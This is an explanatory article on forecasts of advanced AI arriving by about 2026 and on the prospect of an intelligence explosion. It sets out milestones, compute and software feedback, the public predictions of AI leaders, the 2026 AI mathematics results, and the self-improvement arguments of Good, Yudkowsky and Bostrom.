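# Advanced AI by about 2026 and the prospect of an intelligence explosion

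## What the predictions are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. During the 2020s, several heads of AI companies and some independent forecasters predicted that AI at or near this level could arrive in about 2026. Many added that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build better AI, which can help build better AI still, and that this loop might compress years of progress into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good called such an acceleration an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

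The phrase "AGI by 2026" mixes the question of when AI will reach a given level of ability with the question of how fast it will improve after that. Forecasters discuss the first under the heading of "timelines" and the second under "take-off". Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A take-off that lasts months counts as fast, and one that lasts years or decades counts as slow. Some models address only the date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development (R&D), but not how long superintelligence would take after that.

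### Early and slow, late and fast

A model by the researcher Tom Davidson shows how far the two answers can come apart. With Davidson's own settings it put AGI in 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the work of a group that forecasts AI progress. Yet in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* Davidson's best guess was that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless humanity chose to go slower. That is a late date with a fast take-off. (Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

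Conversely, Ajeya Cotra suspects in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI within a few years but very little upheaval for a long time afterwards. Cotra also sketches a "slow" view held by people who do expect upheaval. On this view, even if AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in mid-2028, it will improve AI at an accelerating rate only once machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI. The change therefore takes years, but it still makes the world unrecognisable.

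Whether an early date makes a fast take-off more likely is an open question. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, earlier arrival is correlated with faster take-off, partly because settings that give automation a large effect before a milestone also give it a large effect afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, was not sure that this is right, since far more computing power would already be built and available if the milestone came later. The same reasoning influenced OpenAI's strategy. Its 2023 essay on AGI, quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, called short timelines with a slow take-off the safest combination, in part because less spare compute would have accumulated.

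### Terms with more than one meaning

Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from the word AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined it as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, without specifying which humans or which tasks. Differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, while the median for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a weaker form of AGI in mind, which makes their expected take-off look longer than it would if they measured it from a more demanding level.

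The meaning of "superintelligence" varies similarly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, using the term to include both AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. Neither would necessarily meet the stricter definition given above.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), compares it to tracing one's ancestors by asking who one's parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. Anthropic's narrower definition requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Other AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving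 models, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Self-improvement in this looser sense has gone on for years, because engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. As of October 2026, there was no public example that met Anthropic's definition. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

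AI could improve itself, even autonomously, without causing an intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress far faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no runaway progress in the data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They suggest AI could differ in how large a share of the work on its next generation it would take over.

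### The milestones in order

To avoid the word AGI, the AI Futures Project forecasts a series of narrower milestones, and other forecasters have taken up several of them.

| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
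| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could do all white-collar work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional |

An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company forced to choose would give up its human engineers rather than the AI. Those engineers could still be doing useful work, so the milestone is weaker than "full automation of coding" suggests. A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder mainly in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and learning from the results.

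Moving from there to all white-collar work requires broader ability, and experts disagree about how large a step that is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at a July 2025 workshop found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data and trial and error in each field. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own estimate of how research ability translates into general ability is very rough. Forecasters also measure take-off from different milestones, some from the Automated Coder and others from the Superhuman AI Researcher, so two estimates of "time to superintelligence" may not cover the same period.

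### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) starts as a large neural network whose internal numbers are random. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. The resulting model has wide knowledge but little tendency to carry a task through to completion.

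Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The method is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and coding. It also requires many practice settings. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have written himself.

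Researchers run experiments to learn which network design, mixture of data or training recipe will work best, because neither stage reveals this. They try an idea on a small model, compare the result with a similar model without the change, and judge whether the gain would survive at full scale, where a single training run can last three months or more. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, choose experiments, interpret odd results and allocate compute, and research engineers, who write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. An Automated Coder would take over most of the engineers' work. An AI that automated the scientists' work would be a Superhuman AI Researcher.

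The inputs to AI progress are researchers, compute, data and time. Training the next model, testing ideas for it, serving customers and running AI systems that do research all compete for the same chips. Time is an input because some steps have to wait for others. If a team needs one experiment's result before it can design the next, adding people helps little.

### More compute and better software

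A company can improve its models by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. Forecasters often combine the two as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed to reach a given capability about every four and a half months. At that rate, software efficiency grows by a factor of a little more than six in a year. If a company also tripled its training compute over that year, its effective compute would grow about nineteenfold.

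Software progress and growth in compute are harder to separate than multiplying them implies. Some software advances help only at scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when compute is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce. Part of what looks like past software progress may therefore depend on the growth in compute over the same period. Software work also lets models do things that no earlier model could do, and it is unclear how to weigh a new ability against an old one that now takes less compute.

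The difference between software and hardware matters most for feedback. If AI researchers find a way to run their own model with half the computing power, their company can run twice as many of them on the chips it already owns as soon as it installs the change. Some other software improvements help only after further training, which may take weeks when developers refine an existing model and months when they pre-train a new one. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in 2026, the estimated chance of a very fast take-off fell.

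Feedback through hardware is slower. AI already helps to design chips, but a better design doesn't increase anyone's computing power until factories have made the chips and builders have finished the data centres to hold them, which takes years. An explosion that took months would therefore have to come almost entirely from software. An explosion driven by better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. Over a somewhat longer period, hardware can contribute too. Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, raised the model's estimate of the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model left out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

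### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

One measure of AI ability that recurs throughout the debate is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success to the time people needed. An AI with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. One known weakness of the measure is that the people who set the times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled. Another is that no one knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon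 would be needed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number, so it can compare models even after newer ones score near the maximum on older tests. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. The points have no natural unit, but the AI Futures Project's 2026 model gives one way to interpret them. In that model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and software research adds more each year even when training compute stays fixed. A straight line on the index therefore already represents exponential growth in effective compute, and an acceleration would make the line steeper. Neither index directly measures how much AI speeds up research.

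### What remains in dispute

Participants in the 2025 workshop often misunderstood one another because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes on a growing share of the work, productivity rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, and obstacles are overcome as fast as they appear. In a second, automation proceeds just as far, but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and abilities level off early. The third applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about partial speed-ups. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. In a fourth, researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very rapid while people stay central to it.

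Which of these pictures is right depends on several narrower disputes. Forecasters disagree about what the trend lines imply for dates, how much AI already speeds up its own development, and whether a system that codes well will also choose good research questions. They also disagree about what might slow progress once AI can do the research itself. The possible bottlenecks are ideas that become harder to find, experiments that need scarce compute, training runs that take months, tasks that resist automation, and shortages of data, chips and power. Another dispute is how quickly firms, governments and laboratories outside the AI companies would change what they do, even if AI improved as fast as the boldest forecasts suggest.

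## Predictions of advanced AI by 2026 and the record at the end of the year

The best-known forecast that advanced AI might arrive in 2026 was tentative. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Elon Musk gave similar dates with more confidence, while researchers who relied on surveys or projections of computing costs gave dates decades later.

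### How Anthropic's forecast changed

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and defined powerful AI by six properties, which he summarized in his essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic repeated the forecast to the US government. In its letter to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic made a stronger claim on its web page about the letter, where it wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this to Amodei's essay, which gives 2026 only as the earliest possible date.

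The definition also became easier to meet. Both 2025 versions list four properties instead of six. They require AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei's definition required AI smarter than them. They also drop the requirement that the AI run as millions of fast copies.

In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in late January 2026, Amodei restored the full definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Amodei saw a "decent chance" of the shorter period and a very strong chance of arrival within the next few years. The essay presents "1–2 years" as what Amodei had written in 2024. That period would have ended in October 2026 if counted from October 2024, but it runs to early 2028 if counted from January 2026.

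### Musk's dates and Aschenbrenner's 2027

In April 2024 Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI smarter than any one human would exist around the end of 2025, Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "next year, within two years", a range that includes 2026 (HeraldLIVE, 2024). At Davos on January 22, 2026, he predicted AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and AI smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031 (PPC Land, 2026). His date for AI smarter than any individual had slipped by a year in 21 months. By September he was predicting AI that could do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*.

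In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *Situational Awareness* essay *From GPT-4 to AGI* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a narrower target than Amodei's.

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. Between the two models, training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms added a further factor of 10 to 100. Each trend was still bringing about a threefold gain a year, and spending was rising, so Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow roughly another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 and produce a second jump in ability of the same size. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for the training methods and tools that turn a chatbot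 into an agent able to work by itself.

In this argument, the extrapolation of compute is firmer than the step from a given multiple of compute to a given gain in ability, since equal steps in school age do not mean equal progress. Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison is flawed and that developers were running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress unless they found new methods. The following year, the scenario AI 2027 described in detail how events might unfold on such a timeline.

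### Forecasts that pointed decades later

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra based estimates on biology. They ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the processing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, the processing that all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Several estimates in between assumed an artificial network roughly as powerful as a brain. Cotra then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and the most that anyone would spend on a single training run to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. Weighting the estimates gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.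 In 2022 Cotra moved this date to about 2040.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, had 2,778 respondents and produced the 2047 and 2116 medians in the previous section. Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast answers to public questions, ran two questions on AGI with different thresholds.

| Forecast | Event | Even odds by |
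|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Someone can afford to train transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same | about 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus, late 2024 | One system passes four tests, including a mathematics exam for school leavers and a video game | about 2027 |
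| Metaculus, late 2024 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with expert judges and the assembly of a model car | early 2030s |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two survey medians is odd. Perhaps respondents pictured a surgeon or a teacher when they read "occupation" and something more like a benchmark when they read "task". The gap makes it hard to treat either date as the field's settled opinion. The Metaculus forecasters were late only on the harder question, and their date for the easier one was within about a year of Amodei's earliest date.

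None of these forecasts ruled out an early arrival. The researchers whose median was 2047 also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

### AI's 2026 results in mathematics and computer science

The early forecasters' best evidence came from mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. The company found the proof while testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

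Larger results began in July, when Anthropic's top model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebraic geometry, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that settled or made substantial progress on long-standing open problems, in fields including coding theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once.

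In September OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's proof shows that they sometimes "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point, as Scientific American explained. The company checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their approach, which OpenAI denied. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, because choosing a promising approach is a large part of research.

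On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The older proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The resulting Lean code is 17 million lines long. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had checked it successfully and knew of at least three other successful checks.

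### Powerful AI, clause by clause

Amodei's first property is intelligence beyond that of a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. The essay's first example was proving unsolved theorems, which AI has since done repeatedly. Another was writing difficult codebases from scratch. In January 2026 Amodei reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. This is good evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they surpass the best programmers. A third example was writing extremely good novels, and AI seems to be further behind in writing. When Alpöge asked Claude to put the Riemann proof into words, it produced some 250,000 pages that Alpöge called unreadable. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to the other fields, because a computer can check a proof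 but not a novel or a theory of disease.

The second property requires the AI to be able to use everything a person has when working at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and to do all such work better than the most capable humans. Current agents largely have this access, but they do not outperform the most capable humans at all such work. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that assistants still lose track of information during long tasks, make basic logical mistakes, and do not automatically update what they know when they meet something new.

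Models have come closer to the third property, the ability to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three working days, at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's whole effort on Navier–Stokes took about a week. Models still fall short of the smart employee Amodei compared them to, because an employee who failed half of all three-day assignments would not keep the job.

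The fourth property is hard to score because it sets no standard of performance. Powerful AI does not need a body, but it must be able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A model that sends commands to a laboratory robot literally meets this requirement. If the requirement is to handle physical equipment as well as a trained person does, AI does not meet it.

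Amodei's fifth property requires that the computers that trained the model be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The largest effort with a public figure is again Navier–Stokes, for which OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At that rate of hundreds of dollars per agent, running a million agents for a similar time would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. One project's budget does not show how many copies a company could run if it stopped everything else, so the property may be closer to being met than these figures suggest. Amodei expected large enough computing clusters only by about 2027.

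The last property is that the copies can work independently or together, as people do. The Navier–Stokes agents worked this way on one well-defined problem, but that does not show whether thousands of agents could run something as loosely defined as a drug company.

Under a strict reading of Amodei's definition, powerful AI had not arrived by December 2026, because the second clause requires superiority at every kind of computer work. Under Anthropic's shorter list from 2025, one could reasonably argue that it had, at least in mathematics and programming. Public debate was similarly divided. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that Musk responded to a post about the Riemann hypothesis on November 22 by announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", without saying which model had reached that level. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that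 no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Neither remark refutes the other, because Musk was referring to a proof and LeCun to the physical world, which Amodei's definition mostly leaves out.

### Hassabis and Legg on what is still missing

Two founders of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind think AGI is still ahead, although they define it differently. Demis Hassabis has the more demanding definition, which covers every human cognitive ability. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his remarks at Davos in January 2026. He said that an AGI would have to come up with an important conjecture, not just solve one, or come up with a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. It would also need the physical skill of an athlete. He thought this was five to ten years away. By May he estimated 2030, give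 or take a year, and in October he estimated two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

So the expected wait fell by more than half within a year, and in that time AI solved the kind of problem Hassabis had said would not count. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in agents. Hassabis also acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so the forecast is partly advocacy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about current AI, prefers the January estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

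*'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a test that Hassabis has proposed to distinguish invention from problem-solving. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the model could not simply recall it. Success would be strong evidence that the model could invent, but failure would be less informative, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and the model might fail for lack of data.

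Shane Legg separates two levels of AGI that Hassabis's definition merges. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human abilities, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In December 2025 Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On that timeline, full AGI would arrive in the early 2030s, later than Hassabis now expects AGI under a definition at least as demanding. In Legg's test, the AI must first pass a wide range of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's inner workings then spend months looking for a task that it fails. This search matters because AI abilities are so uneven that a fixed set of tests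 can easily miss the gaps.

In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI had arrived, Legg called the claim premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on November 25 he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%.

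### How early and late forecasts have fared

Few forecasts have stayed unchanged for as long as Legg's. He gave even odds of AGI by 2028 in a 2011 blog post, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In 2023 he repeated the forecast and said he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in two years, and the AI Impacts median for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while Musk's date moved later.

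Cautious forecasters have done badly on specific problems that a computer can check. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how AI would score the following June on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best models went from about 5% to 50% in that time and beat the upper end of the forecast, as Aschenbrenner recounts in Situational Awareness. Predictions about the Riemann hypothesis were also too cautious. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unproved until 2035, and in October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, but the proof came the next month.

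These cases are striking partly because people remember the problems that were solved, and conjectures that stay open as predicted rarely make the news. They also provide little evidence about the broad abilities that Cotra and the AI Impacts respondents had in mind, and a median of 2047 is compatible with those abilities arriving in 2027 or in 2080.

The early forecasts are almost as hard to judge. Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025. By most readings of that phrase he was wrong, since a year later AI was still worse than ordinary people at much of what they do. Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and its absence at the end of the year doesn't prove him wrong. Anthropic's web page made a firmer claim, which runs until early 2027. Aschenbrenner's forecast has another year to run.

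## The case that an intelligence explosion is near

Very capable AI could arrive soon and then improve at an ordinary pace, so people who expect an intelligence explosion need a further argument. Most start from one made more than sixty years ago by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Later writers tried to fill a gap in Good's argument.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

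Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He did not specify how good is good enough. In the better-known version, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a definition: an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

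1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs better than any person does.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, and so better than itself.
4. Its successor is better by enough, and arrives soon enough, for the step to repeat at a growing pace.
5. Machine intelligence then leaves human intelligence far behind.

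Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably" from the third step, but it also requires the fourth, for which he gave no argument. Suppose the first machine beats human designs by 10 points on some scale of ability, the second adds 5 points, the third adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The argument would also fail if each generation brought the same gain but took twice as long to build as the one before, because progress would continue but keep slowing down.

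Good came closest to filling the gap in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good answered that if someone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. Experience in the 2020s suggests that ability rises more slowly with spending than Good expected. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, doubling the training compute raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by less than a third as much as multiplying it by ten.

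Good also thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure does not refute the argument, because none of the five steps depends on when such a machine is built.

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning for an academic audience and named its missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He considered this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. A journal then published replies from 27 authors, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on it.

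### Yudkowsky on returns to reinvested thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the missing premise as a question about investment. If an AI uses some thought to improve AI, how much additional thought does the improvement make possible? *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

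When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived by-products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The outcome therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long a round takes. An AI that improves its own code can quickly use the gain to make further improvements, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them to be built.

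Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In the first, k is below 1 because each further step in ability requires exponentially more work. An AI that invests 1,000 units of effort gets back only the base-10 logarithm of that, or 3 units, and reinvesting those 3 raises its total return to about 3.001. In the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth as it takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would eventually fall to between a month and a year. In the third, k is far above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

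Yudkowsky defended the third. He argued that human inventions from farming to computers had all come from brains that their owners could not enlarge, speed up or redesign, whereas an AI could do all three to itself. His main evidence was that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. If blind selection did not run into sharply diminishing returns, he reasoned, an intelligent designer should not either. Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record incredibly oversimplified. Another weakness is that his evidence covers only the difficulty of improving ape brains up to the human level, whereas AI developers want to know about the range above it.

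He also expected self-improving systems either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with only a narrow range in between. That prediction has little bearing on how AI development has worked so far, with people and AI at a company improving the next model together. His concrete scenario is also dated. In it, an AI becomes smart enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind system, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but this did not lead to molecular factories.

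Yudkowsky's ranking of ways to use computing power has held up better. He thought that more minds would help less than bigger or faster minds, and that better-designed minds would help most, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Later versions of the argument are mostly based on the number of AI copies that could be run. If he was right, they underestimate the effect of copies that are cleverer than the people they replace.

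### Bostrom's ratio

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compressed the problem into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, notes that the equation is true by definition. It therefore cannot show that an explosion will happen, but it separates the two quantities anyone predicting one has to estimate.

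Bostrom's key moment is the "crossover", when the system starts to supply most of the effort that improves it. If optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence after this point and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same absolute amount each year, which is a falling percentage. The percentage rate climbs only if recalcitrance falls or optimization power grows faster than intelligence. Measured in effective compute, AI already improves exponentially, so exponential growth would count as an explosion only if it were far faster than it is now.

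The guide gives an example that is far from crossover. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, making its search engine 10% faster would save the company about 0.05% of its working time. This feedback is real but very weak, and it would become strong only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

Bostrom expected the move from human level to superintelligence to take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out a slower one. He thought this partly because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low around human level. One last insight might complete a nearly finished design, a new AI might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy much more hardware. A commenter on the guide doubted this, because developers would have used up the easy improvements on the way to human level. Events have supported this doubt.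 Developers trained language models on much of the public internet years before those models could help with research, and they now spend enormous sums on chips. The arguments of the 2020s rest almost entirely on the remaining part of Bostrom's case, the growth of optimization power, meaning the effort applied to improving AI.

### From automated coding to an automated research staff

The current argument depends on a company having AI that does the work of its research staff, rather than on one machine that rewrites itself. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI.

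Coding is the first part of AI development to be automated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Research would follow as AI learns to choose experiments and interpret the results. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated earlier than most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work.

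Good did not foresee the next step, which is copying. Training a top human researcher takes decades, but a company that has trained one AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate the number from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

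The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, a company would still have far more researchers than it has now. But the estimate measures only hours of thought, and research also uses other resources.

Finally, the automated staff improves the software, which lets the company run more copies, or better ones, on the same chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

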